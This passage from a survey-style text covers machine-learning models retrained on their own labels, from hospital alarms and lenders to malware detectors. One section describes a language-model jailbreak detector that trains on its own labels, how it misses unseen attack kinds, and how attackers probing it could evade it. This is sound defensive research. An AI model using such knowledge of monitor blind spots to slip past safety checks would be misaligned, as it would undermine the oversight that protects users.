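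As in the earlier paper, only false positives change labels. In most of the experiments every false positive does so, as if doctors always followed the model, which the researchers call a worst case. They leave out correct alarms that look false in the record because doctors acted on them and saved the patient. These label errors result from the detector's successes and need different remedies. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied such errors for CHARTwatch, a system that warns of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital. They estimated that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up.

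The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. People commonly pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines recall with precision. For the first models, this gave false-positive rates of 19% on the hospital data, 12% on the income data and 36% on the credit data. Adam and colleagues recommend setting a minimum acceptable F1 score, then choosing the threshold that meets it with the fewest false positives. On the hospital data, this lowered the false-positive rate to 9%. The model's F1 score was slightly worse at first, but its AUC was better on average from about 2002, and the deeper network eventually had the better F1 score too.

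They also compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. One model had a false-positive rate of 20%, but only a random half of its errors changed a label. Another had a false-positive rate of 10%, and all its errors changed a label. The two had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, yet the first model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only the errors that score near it and leaves the most confident ones in place. Random correction removes some errors at every score, so the retraining data still contain evidence against the model's worst mistakes, which is a reason for random audits whatever the threshold.

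Model capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern the model can fit, made no clear difference when the false-positive rate was 10%. At 20%, the logistic regression deteriorated far less than the deeper networks. With correct labels, however, the four-layer network overtook the logistic regression once it had enough data. A team that chooses a model using clean historical data may therefore well choose the one that repeated retraining will damage most. The researchers suggest simulating several updates with wrong labels before choosing.

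Deep networks did much better with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both greatly slowed the deterioration of the four-layer network at a false-positive rate of 20%, and dropout worked slightly better.

The effect of retraining frequency depended on whether old data was kept. When the training set kept all past samples, the researchers found no significant difference between updating every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 samples. With a sliding window, which discards the oldest samples as new ones arrive, more frequent updates did significantly more harm. The window at first contained some of the original, correctly labelled data, but once that was gone, the model learned only from samples that earlier models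 had influenced.

The line of twenty groups illustrates how strong this effect can be. With a threshold of 0.7 and only the latest labels, the detector loses a group in every round. If it trains on equally weighted labels from all rounds so far, it still loses group 8 in the first round. But group 8 keeps some of its old positive labels, and these support group 7, which drops out only in round 10. Group 6 follows in round 91. The decline has not stopped, but an operator would probably have replaced the whole system by then.

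Old data can make a model worse when conditions change, but neither keeping it nor dropping it is safe in general. Adam and colleagues (2020) note that earlier research on the same hospital's records found retraining on only the past year's data to be the best way to handle a change of computer system. In their simulated loop, it was one of the worst approaches. When Pombal and colleagues dropped older applications from training, the gap between the believed and true false-positive rates seemed to narrow, but the difference between older and younger applicants grew.

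### The remedies that Adam and colleagues tried

The 2022 paper tests several ways of finding or discounting the wrong labels. Some give each new sample a value and discard the samples with the lowest values. Leave-one-out retrains the model without a given sample and checks whether its performance on trusted data improves. Data Shapley averages the same comparison over many subsets of the training data. Another method, which needs much less computation, discards the positive labels the model was least confident about.

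On the income data, all three methods found randomly placed wrong labels better than chance. Wrong labels that came from the model's own errors were harder to find, and the confidence method, which takes little compute, did best. On the credit data, no method found those errors better than chance. These errors are hard to find because a model's false positives are the benign samples that it scores most like positives, so a method that relies on a similar model tends to miss them.

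Adam and colleagues then compared the remedies that need fewer resources over repeated updates. The crudest, discarding every new sample that the model had predicted to be positive, worked best on the hospital data. A method that gives less weight to samples that pull the model away from a trusted validation set came second, though it did worse than no remedy when the labels were correct. Hausman rescaling came third. It builds the known false-positive rate into the model's predicted probabilities during training and adds almost no computation. The order was similar on the income data, though Hausman rescaling helped less there.

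Discarding predicted positives also performed best in the 2020 paper, where it nearly matched an ideal method that removed all the wrong labels and no others. However, discarding them there improved the AUC on these data even without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit may have nothing to do with wrong labels.

### Whether the results carry over to missed positives

In all these experiments, false positives change the labels. Adam and colleagues write that the same results hold symmetrically when false negatives change them, but they ran no experiment to test this. The claim is algebraically correct, because swapping the two classes turns their worst case into the checked-flag loop. In their worst case, the training target is 1 above the threshold and the true probability η(x) below it. In the checked-flag loop, the target is η(x) above the threshold and 0 below it.

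But swapping the names also swaps the sizes of the classes. In the hospital data, survivors make up 90% of patients, so a false-positive rate of 20% wrongly labels 18% of all patients as deaths, compared with 10% who really died. When positives are rare, missed positives can't outnumber the correct benign labels. In the running example, they are 200 of 99,200 benign labels. An exact mirror image of the hospital experiment would need a detector for something that 90% of samples have.

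The advice on thresholds applies in reverse. A higher threshold slows the damage when false positives corrupt the labels, but when the corruption comes from missed positives, as on the line, a lower threshold slows it and gives the operator more to check. The advice to prefer simple models is less certain to apply. On the line, the blurring detector with a threshold of 0.7 ends up missing every positive, while an exact copier keeps its recall of 80%.

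Discarding every predicted positive, the best remedy in the hospital simulation, would be the worst one here. It would mean discarding every unflagged sample, since those are the ones whose labels the detector may have got wrong. In the simulation, predicted positives initially made up between 18% and 28% of new patients, consisting of 18% false alarms plus however many of the 10% who died the model had identified. The remaining patients, at least 72%, all had correct labels and included the deaths the model had failed to predict, so each update still trained the model on its misses. In the running example, discarding the unflagged samples would also leave only correct labels, but it would remove all 200 missed positives, along with the ordinary benign samples that a detector needs for comparison.

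The hospital models also kept their original training data, which had correct labels for every kind of patient, so they always had examples from the discarded region. An operator with such a data set can discard new unflagged samples and rely on the old ones for that region, though fraud that appeared after the old data was collected would stay unknown if it scored below the threshold. An operator whose labels have always come from the loop has no such data set to rely on.

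### Training only on checked samples

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly training on only the checked samples can go. Their main example is a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Performative prediction studies models that change the population they make predictions about, as when people alter their finances to qualify for a loan. Earlier work showed that if such changes are mild enough, retraining on the latest data settles on a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces. That result assumes that the lender sees everyone's label.

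The paper's counterexample does not require the population to react. In it, every applicant would repay, and a single feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. The model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative numbers into nearly 0. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5.

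With everyone's labels, the best choice is θ = 0, because a larger θ improves the predictions for a tenth of applicants and worsens them for nine tenths. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. The largest θ allowed, B, fits those labels best, so the lender moves to B and stays there. With B = 5, the model gives the rejected 90% a repayment probability of 0.7%, although all of them would have repaid. The error has no upper limit, because B can be any size.

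The example is contrived. The model is too simple to represent the fact that everyone repays, and a lender whose model had one more parameter might have discovered this by luck. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how far wrong a typical lender goes.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Credit scores rose or fell after each decision, and the lender had to keep its average scores for Black and white applicants close together. A lender that trained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the stable model than a lender that used the paper's method. Reusing applicants accepted in earlier rounds made almost no difference.

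Their method keeps the rejected applicants in training and assumes nearly the worst about them. It needs a limit L on how fast the probability of repayment can change as the features change. If applicants at one point repay with probability 0.8, then those at a distance d must repay with a probability between 0.8 − Ld and 0.8 + Ld. The method trains on observed labels where they exist and elsewhere uses a penalty high enough to cover every probability in that range. The paper proves a bound on how far the resulting model can be from the stable one, and the bound is tighter when the ranges are narrower. In the simulation, the method's losses closely matched those of a lender who saw every label.

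L is difficult to set because, as Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge, a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn it from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment they estimate it by accepting a few applicants at random. The estimate need not be exact, since their results changed little when they set L 50% too high or too low. But the method helps little where the share of positives changes abruptly. On the line of twenty groups, that share drops from 90% in group 10 to 0% in group 11. A valid L must allow for a drop that steep between any two neighbouring groups, so even if group 8 is known to be 90% positive, group 9 could be anywhere from 0% to 100% positive.

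### How much a few independent labels help

So far, every label outside the original training data has come from the loop. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study a mixture of human and model labels. In each round, people label m new samples drawn from the original population, the current model labels k more, and a new model is trained on these and all the earlier data. They examine how far a measure of overall bias in the model's predictions, such as the share of one class, can drift from its true value.

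Their answer depends on how much bias one round of training adds. Suppose that a model's predictions are never more than δ further off than the labels it trained on. After many rounds, let the training labels be off by b. The model's predictions are then off by at most b + δ. New data consists of human labels, which are not off at all, and model labels, so on average it is off by at most (b + δ) × k / (m + k). If the training set has settled down, this must equal b, which gives b = δk / m. The model itself is therefore off by at most

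δ(m + k) / m

The limit is 5δ if people label a fifth of the new samples and 2δ if they label half, however many rounds follow. The proof assumes that the population doesn't change and that δ doesn't grow as the training set grows.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on small synthetic images in ten classes, half of them dogs. They began with 50,000 correctly labelled images and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of images the model classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images and by 0.3 points when it labelled half, both within the limit. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively over the same rounds because the training set had grown tenfold, so an engineer tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

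The limit is less informative when δ is large. In a second experiment, the model labelled photographs of activities, and the researchers looked at activities where most of the people pictured were women. The true share of women was about 70%, but the first model already predicted 90%, so δ was at least 20 points. Adding five times 20, or even twice 20, to 70% gives more than 100%, so the limit excluded nothing. After 16 rounds, the models predicted women in 97% of cases when they labelled 80% of the new data, and in 95% when they labelled half. Most of the distortion came from the first training run, before any model-labelled data was added.

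Taori and Hashimoto attribute the difference to how a model handles uncertainty. In a set of photographs of hospital staff, two thirds might be nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, which raises the share of nurse labels in the next training set. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps that share at two thirds. A detector with a threshold behaves like the first model. If 30% of a certain type of payment is fraudulent and the threshold is 0.5, a self-training loop labels all payments of that type benign in the first round, including the fraudulent ones.

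In their experiments with text, a language model that searched for the most probable continuation produced more and more quotation marks, from 2.5 per text to 5.7 in 13 rounds. One that sampled its words at random went only from 0.4 to 0.6. Training the first model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, reduced its final figure to 0.8. Close fitting made things worse in Adam and colleagues' experiments, but those measured something different. A model that memorises its labels tends to reproduce their overall proportions, including those of rare labels, which keeps the proportions stable. It also reproduces wrong labels where they occur, which damages a ranking of patients.

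In the formula, m counts human labels for samples drawn from the whole population. Investigators in the checked-flag loop supply hundreds of labels per round, but only for samples that the detector chose, so m is zero and the formula gives no limit. If people also labelled a random 1% of new samples, the limit would be 100δ. Only 1% of samples in the running example are positive, so this limit would still allow the detector to miss all of them unless δ were below 0.01 percentage points. A small random sample is far more useful for measuring how many positives the detector misses than for diluting the wrong labels.

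### Loops that settle, spread or fluctuate

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study such loops more generally, for models that predict a number instead of a class. They track the distribution of the model's errors across rounds, where f_t(x) is the density of errors of size x in round t. Their main theorem applies when f_t(x) is never more than ψ_t · |g(ψ_t · x)|, where g is a fixed function and ψ_t describes how narrow the distribution is. All the errors shrink to zero if ψ_t grows without limit, and they spread out without limit if ψ_t falls to zero.

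Veprikov and colleagues tested this with linear models on two synthetic data sets of 2,000 samples. When the model's exact predictions replaced all the true values, the errors shrank to zero. When the replacements also had a lot of random noise, the errors kept spreading. When predictions replaced only a tenth of the values, the errors stayed about the same. These errors are measured against the recorded values, which by then are mostly the model's own predictions, so zero error means that the model's new predictions match its earlier ones. A recall of 100% on the collected labels is misleading for the same reason.

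A falling training loss is no better as a sign that a model is learning correctly. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ten classes and interfered with the labels of one. Half the time, if the model classified an image of that class correctly, they changed the label to the model's next most likely answer, and if the model was wrong, they made its wrong answer the label. The training loss rose briefly and then fell, as it would in a healthy run. Accuracy on the class ended between 23% and 50% on average, depending on how long the interference lasted, though longer interference did not always lead to lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues designed these errors to do harm, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what happens in retraining loops where errors arise naturally.

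Errors in a working loop can similarly come and go. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), robots improve through practice, and a classifier that retrains along with them judges whether each attempt succeeded. The share of failures it accepted as successes averaged 5% in the first generation and peaked at 32% in the sixth, but did not rise steadily in between. The share was above 20% in 31 of 114 generations.

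Some of these errors came from a weakness that the classifier had before retraining began. In one generation, the robot found this weakness and the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. A copy frozen before the loop began gave two of those failures scores of 0.96 and 0.95. Retraining caused the errors in three other generations. The previous round had produced no failures, so the classifier had no new examples of failure to learn from, and it then accepted attempts that the frozen copy rejected. An operator who compared only two rounds of such a loop could conclude that the errors were growing, shrinking or absent, depending on which two they picked.

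## When training on a detector's own labels works and when it fails

When Piet and colleagues let a jailbreak detector label its own training data for nine months, it found more jailbreaks than a copy that was never retrained, even though in theory a flexible model trained this way only copies the old detector's decisions. Some malware detectors retrained in similar loops have ended up flagging almost every file, or almost none. Much of the difference comes from how accurate the detector is at the start and how much the samples change between rounds.

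### A jailbreak detector that labels its own data

The test used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Piet and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to classify the prompts, using human labels for the first month. They compared three detectors over the remaining months. The first was not retrained. The second was retrained every week on all the data so far, with true labels. The third was retrained on the same schedule, but with its own labels for prompts after the first month.

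| Detector | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed detector missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, while the self-trained detector missed 3, the same as the detector trained on true labels. These are averages over ten runs, with an uncertainty of less than 1 per 1,000 for the retrained detectors and 20 per 1,000 for the fixed one. By the last month of data, the fixed detector missed 55 of every 1,000 at that setting, while the self-trained detector still missed 3.

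The self-trained detector learned to detect prompts that its first version would have missed, even though no one pointed out its misses. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how gradually jailbreaks changed. Each week's detector could still label nearly all of the new ones correctly, and training on those prepared it for the following week.

### Following positives that move slowly

An invented example shows how this can happen. A detector uses one feature and flags any sample with a value of 4 or above. Benign samples have values spread evenly from 0 to 2, and positives have values from 6 to 8. Every week, all the values fall by 1.5.

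After one week the positives lie between 4.5 and 6.5, and the detector still labels everything correctly. There are no samples between 0.5 and 4.5, so a new detector can have its threshold anywhere in that gap and fit all the old detector's labels. If training puts the threshold in the middle of the gap, it moves to 2.5. In the second week the positives lie between 3 and 5, and the new detector finds them all. The old threshold of 4 would miss half of them, and all of the positives in the third week.

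Now suppose the operator retrains only every two weeks. By then the positives lie between 3 and 5, and the detector labels half of them benign. The only threshold consistent with those labels is 4, so the new detector makes the same decisions as the old one. Two weeks later the positives lie between 0 and 2, and the new detector flags nothing.

The detector's threshold can move because there is a gap in the samples around its old position. If samples had filled that gap, a detector that fitted its labels would have had to keep the old threshold, as a self-trained copy does when the population is stable.

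Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, work out when this process is safe. In their version, each new classifier trains only on the latest samples, labelled by the classifier before it. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), a later analysis, defines the procedure in the same way. Kumar and colleagues assume that the share of positives stays constant and that in every round some linear classifier could separate most of the data with a margin γ, which is the distance it keeps between its boundary and the samples. They also assume that neither class moves by more than a distance ρ between rounds, and that ρ is smaller than γ. Then

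new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) × old loss + α + a term that shrinks as the number of samples grows

where α is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind could achieve on the new data. The loss runs from 0 to 1 and counts a sample as partly wrong if it is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it.

If the classes are perfectly separable, the data unlimited and the first classifier faultless, the loss stays at zero for any number of rounds. Otherwise the loss can multiply with each round. When the samples move by half the margin in each round, the upper bound on the loss quadruples each time, so a detector that starts with a loss of 1% has no useful guarantee after three rounds. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data. By their formula, an initial loss of 1% can reach 50% within 14 rounds. The loss will grow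 more slowly on most real data, but weekly retraining reaches 14 rounds in little more than three months.

Training also has to push the boundary towards the middle of the gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that without regularisation, a model can fit its own labels perfectly, however much data it has, by becoming more confident without changing any decision. They tested retraining on portraits of American high-school students, which the model classified by gender. The model learned from labelled photographs taken between 1905 and about 1935, retrained on its own labels for 14,000 later ones, and then classified photographs from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy on the final photographs was 75% with no retraining and 77% when the model went straight from the oldest photographs to the newest. Retraining through the years in order raised accuracy to 84% with regularisation, but only to 77% without it. On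 images of handwritten digits that rotated gradually, removing regularisation cut accuracy from 88% to 46%.

A shift is "gradual" here only if individual samples move a little at a time, so a slow change in the mixture of samples does not qualify. Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing old images with a slowly growing share of the newest ones, and gradual self-training didn't help. For a fraud detector, a scheme unlike any earlier one therefore counts as a large jump, even if it starts with a handful of payments and takes a year to spread. The detector labels the first payments genuine and then does the same with the rest.

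### Where the jailbreak result stops holding

Piet and colleagues tested the limits of their method, and their results largely fit this theory. When people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, its recall was 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for the detector that was never retrained. At 0.3%, it still had the higher recall, 97.3% against 95.5%. They ran this comparison only once, so the half-point deficit at 1% may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the self-trained detector and the one given true labels, which had a recall of 99.8% at both rates.

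With one week of initial labels, retraining monthly instead of weekly also lowered recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate, from 97.3% to 95.6%, almost exactly what the fixed detector achieved. With a month of initial labels, monthly retraining did just as well as weekly retraining in the final month of data. Apparently, the jailbreaks could change more between rounds without reducing recall when the detector started out more accurate.

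Two models that need less compute gave a similar result. Piet and colleagues trained only a classification head, a small final layer on top of an otherwise unchanged language model. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-training lowered its recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, whereas training on true labels raised it to 99.9%. The head could therefore represent the right boundary, but errors in its own labels limited its recall. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, improved from 93.5% to 94.6% on its own labels and to 99.7% on true ones. Both initially missed more positives than the larger model, so their own labels marked more positives as benign.

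To save computing time, Piet and colleagues retrained the larger model each week on only the half of the new prompts that it was least certain about. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's recall. The model's own labels are most likely to be wrong on the samples it is uncertain about, even though those samples are the most useful for a human to label.

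The self-trained detector failed most on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues generated two kinds of prompt that do not occur in the data set. Of the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels is unlikely to fix this, because those labels would mark the missed attacks as benign.

The data set also favoured self-training. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 reusable templates, each combined with a different harmful request. Piet and colleagues drew ten of these a day, choosing templates by their popularity on a public website at the time. Many jailbreaks in a given week were therefore near-copies of ones from earlier weeks. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who tested prompts against the detector would look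 for the kind of abrupt change in prompts that self-training cannot follow.

About one prompt in six was a jailbreak. At that proportion, if the detector assigned labels with a recall of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 0.5% of its positive labels would be wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same detector would produce about as many false alarms as correct flags, so about half of its positive labels would be wrong. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that benign prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in real use, but they did not repeat the experiment at a realistic ratio.

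The "true" labels are not entirely reliable either, since nobody read most of the benign prompts. The 54 jailbreaks found by hand would have made up 0.27% of the benign data. If a detector caught a jailbreak that was still labelled benign, it would be counted as a false positive. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags only about 20 of the 19,650 benign prompts, so even a few dozen undiscovered jailbreaks could distort the results at that rate.

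Piet and colleagues do not recommend relying on self-training alone. They built a second detector that never trains on the first one's labels and judges a prompt by whether it makes a language model give harmful replies. It is less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, but it caught 51% and 79% of the two unseen kinds of jailbreak that drew harmful replies. When it checked every prompt the first detector had let through, the two detectors' combined recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and their false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%.

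The researchers considered using the self-trained detector to choose which prompts the second detector examines, but decided against it because both would then miss the same samples. They instead used OpenAI's Moderation API, which had also selected prompts for them to read by hand. A jailbreak that this filter cannot recognise would pass the second detector and be scored as a benign prompt correctly let through, so the test can't reveal such misses.

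### Malware detectors that end at one extreme

Several years earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) had also reported an encouraging result for malware in *DroidEvolver*, which describes an Android malware detector made up of several simple models. The models vote on each app, and any model that has come to disagree with the others retrains on the voted label as if it were correct. Starting from 6,286 apps dated 2011, DroidEvolver achieved an F1 score of 95.27%, which fell by only about 1% a year over the next five years. But slightly more than half of the apps in the data were malicious, a much higher share than in an app store.

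*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the system with more realistic proportions of benign and malicious apps. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) recount in *ADAPT* that its performance then dropped suddenly and severely. The models had begun to learn from their own wrong labels, which made them more confident in the same mistakes, a problem malware researchers call self-poisoning. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but it also deteriorated quickly when trained only on its own labels.

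Alam and colleagues compared several self-training methods on two sets of Android apps (Drebin and APIGraph), two of Windows programs (BODMAS and EMBER) and one of PDF documents. Their own method, ADAPT, can be used with different kinds of model, and the table shows it with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They also modified Adaptive Random Forest, a general method for data that changes over time, to train on its own labels. Each cell gives the percentage of malware missed, then the percentage of benign files flagged, both averaged over the test periods and five runs.

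| Data | XGBoost, never retrained | Adaptive Random Forest | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 65.6 / 0.66 | 45.8 / 9.88 | 47.1 / 7.84 | 56.6 / 0.24 | 41.2 / 0.52 |
| APIGraph | 42.7 / 0.97 | 25.0 / 5.28 | 65.6 / 0.33 | 22.2 / 2.26 | 17.6 / 0.67 |
| BODMAS | 1.23 / 0.30 | 2.28 / 2.13 | 1.83 / 15.1 | 0.61 / 0.24 | 0.61 / 0.21 |
| EMBER | 11.4 / 3.58 | 1.78 / 91.8 | 22.8 / 24.9 | 8.70 / 4.45 | 10.1 / 3.46 |
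| PDF | 3.17 / 0.14 | 80.0 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 19.3 | 2.03 / 0.10 | 1.04 / 0.09 |

Adaptive Random Forest failed in opposite ways on EMBER and the PDF documents. On EMBER it flagged nearly everything, so it missed less than 2% of the malware but also flagged 92% of the benign files. On the PDF documents it raised almost no false alarms but missed 80% of the malware.

A detector that flags nothing labels every new sample benign, and a successor trained only on those labels will also flag nothing. Likewise, a successor trained only on the labels of a detector that flags everything will flag everything. Repeated retraining can move a detector toward either extreme, depending on which errors happen to dominate early on, so an operator who watches only for missed malware or only for false alarms may be watching for the wrong failure.

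A single summary figure can also make the collapse look like mediocre performance. Adaptive Random Forest had an F1 score of 69.7% on EMBER, but a program that flagged every file would score about 69%, because about 53% of the test files are malware.

Part of the failure on EMBER may come from poor settings. Alam and colleagues tuned the methods on labelled data from BODMAS and applied the same settings to EMBER, which may have hurt some methods more than others. Adaptive Random Forest and DroidEvolver++ are also the two methods in the comparison that update without reusing their original, correctly labelled data. Two others, Insomnia and MORSE, keep that data in training. Neither flagged more than 6.4% of benign files on any data set, and they did worst relative to the never-retrained models on the PDF documents, where Insomnia missed 15% of the malware. The methods differ in other respects,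 so we cannot conclude from this comparison alone that the original labels made the difference.

Even the successful results are more modest than in the jailbreak study. On Drebin, ADAPT reduced the share of malware missed from 65.6% to 56.6%, little more than a third of the improvement from training on true labels. The main reason is probably that the original Drebin model missed about two thirds of the new malware, so it classified most of the examples it could have learned from as benign. The jailbreak detector recognised nearly all of the new positives.

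### Separate thresholds for benign and malware labels

ADAPT leaves doubtful samples out of training, and it requires much more confidence for a benign label than for a malware label. With XGBoost on APIGraph, the base threshold was a benign probability of 0.97 for benign labels and a malware probability of 0.70 for malware labels. At these thresholds, files with a malware probability between 0.03 and 0.70 get no label and are left out of that month's training. If a bank used the same rule, it would leave out the thief's payment that scored 0.41 instead of training on it as "genuine".

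The reasoning is that malware writers change their programs to look benign, while developers of ordinary apps have no reason to make theirs look malicious. So a file that looks slightly malicious usually is, and a file that looks only fairly benign may be malware in disguise. Alam and colleagues found that, on average, their models were less confident about malware than about benign files. Requiring a confidence of 0.97 for both labels would therefore exclude the disguised malware that is most useful for training.

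The thresholds also move with the data. Each month, ADAPT takes the average confidence of the model's malware predictions and computes

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

and it does the same for benign predictions. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5 and a base threshold of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.90 gives a malware threshold of 0.80. If the malware changes and the average falls to 0.80, the threshold drops to 0.75 and lets in samples that it would have excluded a month earlier. This helps the detector to keep up with gradual change, although a model that is losing confidence because it has gone wrong will also see its standards fall.

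In the first six months of APIGraph's test period, using ADAPT's benign threshold for both classes raised the share of malware missed from 26.6% to 31.2% for random forests and from 21.4% to 25.1% for a neural network. For XGBoost, the share rose only slightly, from 16.0% to 16.8%. Other parts of ADAPT may matter as much. One is mixup, which trains the model on blends of two samples and their labels so that its confidence scores are closer to its real accuracy. For the neural network, removing mixup hurt performance more than removing the separate thresholds.

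Because its malware threshold is lenient, ADAPT mislabelled benign apps as malware more often than it mislabelled malware as benign throughout the APIGraph test, and the problem worsened after four years. With XGBoost, false alarms rose from 0.97% to 2.26% of benign apps. Over the whole test, it found about 2,800 more malicious apps but raised roughly 2,300 more false alarms. The wrong labels affected the neural network less, and both its misses and its false alarms fell.

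ADAPT still depends on later human labels, although it never trains on them. For Drebin and APIGraph, Alam and colleagues chose the thresholds and other settings by testing 200 combinations on six months of correctly labelled data from after the training period. An operator without such data would have to guess the settings.

### Malware families that the detector has not seen

*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same university, has a cruder version of this asymmetry. In each round, it keeps the original labelled data and adds samples labelled by a neural network. It picks malware samples at random from those the network scored as more than 60% likely to be malware, then adds an equal number of the samples scored as most likely to be benign. On Android apps, its F1 score averaged 53.8%, compared with 23.3% for DroidEvolver++, which would have done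 slightly better with no updates. MORPH also showed mild signs of self-poisoning, but only towards the end of the two-year test.

According to the *MORPH* paper, a detector trained on its own labels can learn a new malware family only if it labels at least some of that family's samples correctly. This is more likely when the family has many samples. The Windows data contained about 100 times as much malware per month as the Android data, so each new family arrived in many variants, and the detector recognised a few of them. In the Android data, only 45 of the 122 families in the training set had five or more samples. A new family there might consist of two or three apps, and if the detector missed all of them, it had no correct labels from which to learn the family.

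A new malware family can also have features similar to those of known families. In a further test of ADAPT on EMBER, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi looked each month at the five most common families that the model had not seen. ADAPT mistook only 9.8% of those samples for benign files and most of the others for families it already knew. By contrast, the jailbreak detector missed about nine tenths of its unfamiliar attacks. Whether samples are unseen is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will perform.

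*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses two models, each with a different representation of the program. The first turns the file's bytes into a small grey image and trains on old labelled images and new unlabelled ones together, so that it learns features that old and new malware share. It then labels the new files. A filter discards labels that have low confidence or look out of place in their class, and the second model trains on the remaining files, using a map of the paths that each program's instructions can take. Because the second model uses different features, it cannot simply copy the first model's boundary.

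On Windows malware from March to December 2024, this method came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on true labels. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. The method worked best when every class had at least 244 new samples, and did worse on a data set where some classes had very few. The filter keeps only somewhat more than half of the new files, and those it discards may well include the ones that have changed most.

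When changes in the data are small or abrupt, people have to provide some labels. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) sends the samples that look least like earlier data to an analyst. It also waits a fixed time before adding new samples to the store of examples used for later training, so that wrong labels can be found before the system trains on them repeatedly.

### How many rounds to run

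Training on a model's own labels might help even without drift. If the original labels contain random mistakes, a model's predictions may be more accurate than the labels it learned from, and a successor trained on those predictions may be better still. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse the limits of this improvement. They study linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, with more features than training samples and no drift.

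People supply noisy labels only for the first round. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of samples, and a new model fits those labels exactly. When there are more features than samples, many models fit equally well, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Each new model therefore keeps only the part of the old model that affects the old model's predictions on the new samples. Random noise is spread over all directions in the feature space, so most of it disappears quickly. The real signal fades much more slowly if it lies in a direction in which samples vary a great deal, because it then affects the predictions on nearly every set of samples.

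Wu and colleagues derive a formula for each kind of error. Let s be the variance of the samples in the direction of the signal, compared with 1 in every other direction, let r² be the strength of the signal, and let τ be the number of features per sample minus one. After t rounds of self-training, the error from forgetting the signal is

r²s × (1 − (s / (s + τ))^(t + 1))²

which grows with every round. The error from noise is divided by 1 + τ in every round, apart from a small addition caused by drawing new samples. The table gives the results of these formulas, rounded, for s = 25, r² = 1, two features per sample and label noise with a variance of 4. A model that had forgotten everything would have an error of 25.

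| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point here after three rounds. An operator who saw three rounds of improvement and kept retraining would lose most of the benefit by the tenth. The best stopping point depends on the data. Wu and colleagues give a method for estimating it without new labels, but the method relies on the assumptions of their model. If there are at least as many samples as features, retraining has no effect, because each new model is identical to the old one.

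The theory applies only partly to detectors. Self-training removes independent random errors, like those of the clerk who loses one fraud report in five. A detector's misses are concentrated in particular regions, where they look like a consistent pattern, so there is little reason to expect repeated fitting to remove them. Wu and colleagues also leave the original labels out of every later round, so their model loses the information in those labels faster than one that keeps using them.

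### Labels from a fixed or an updated model

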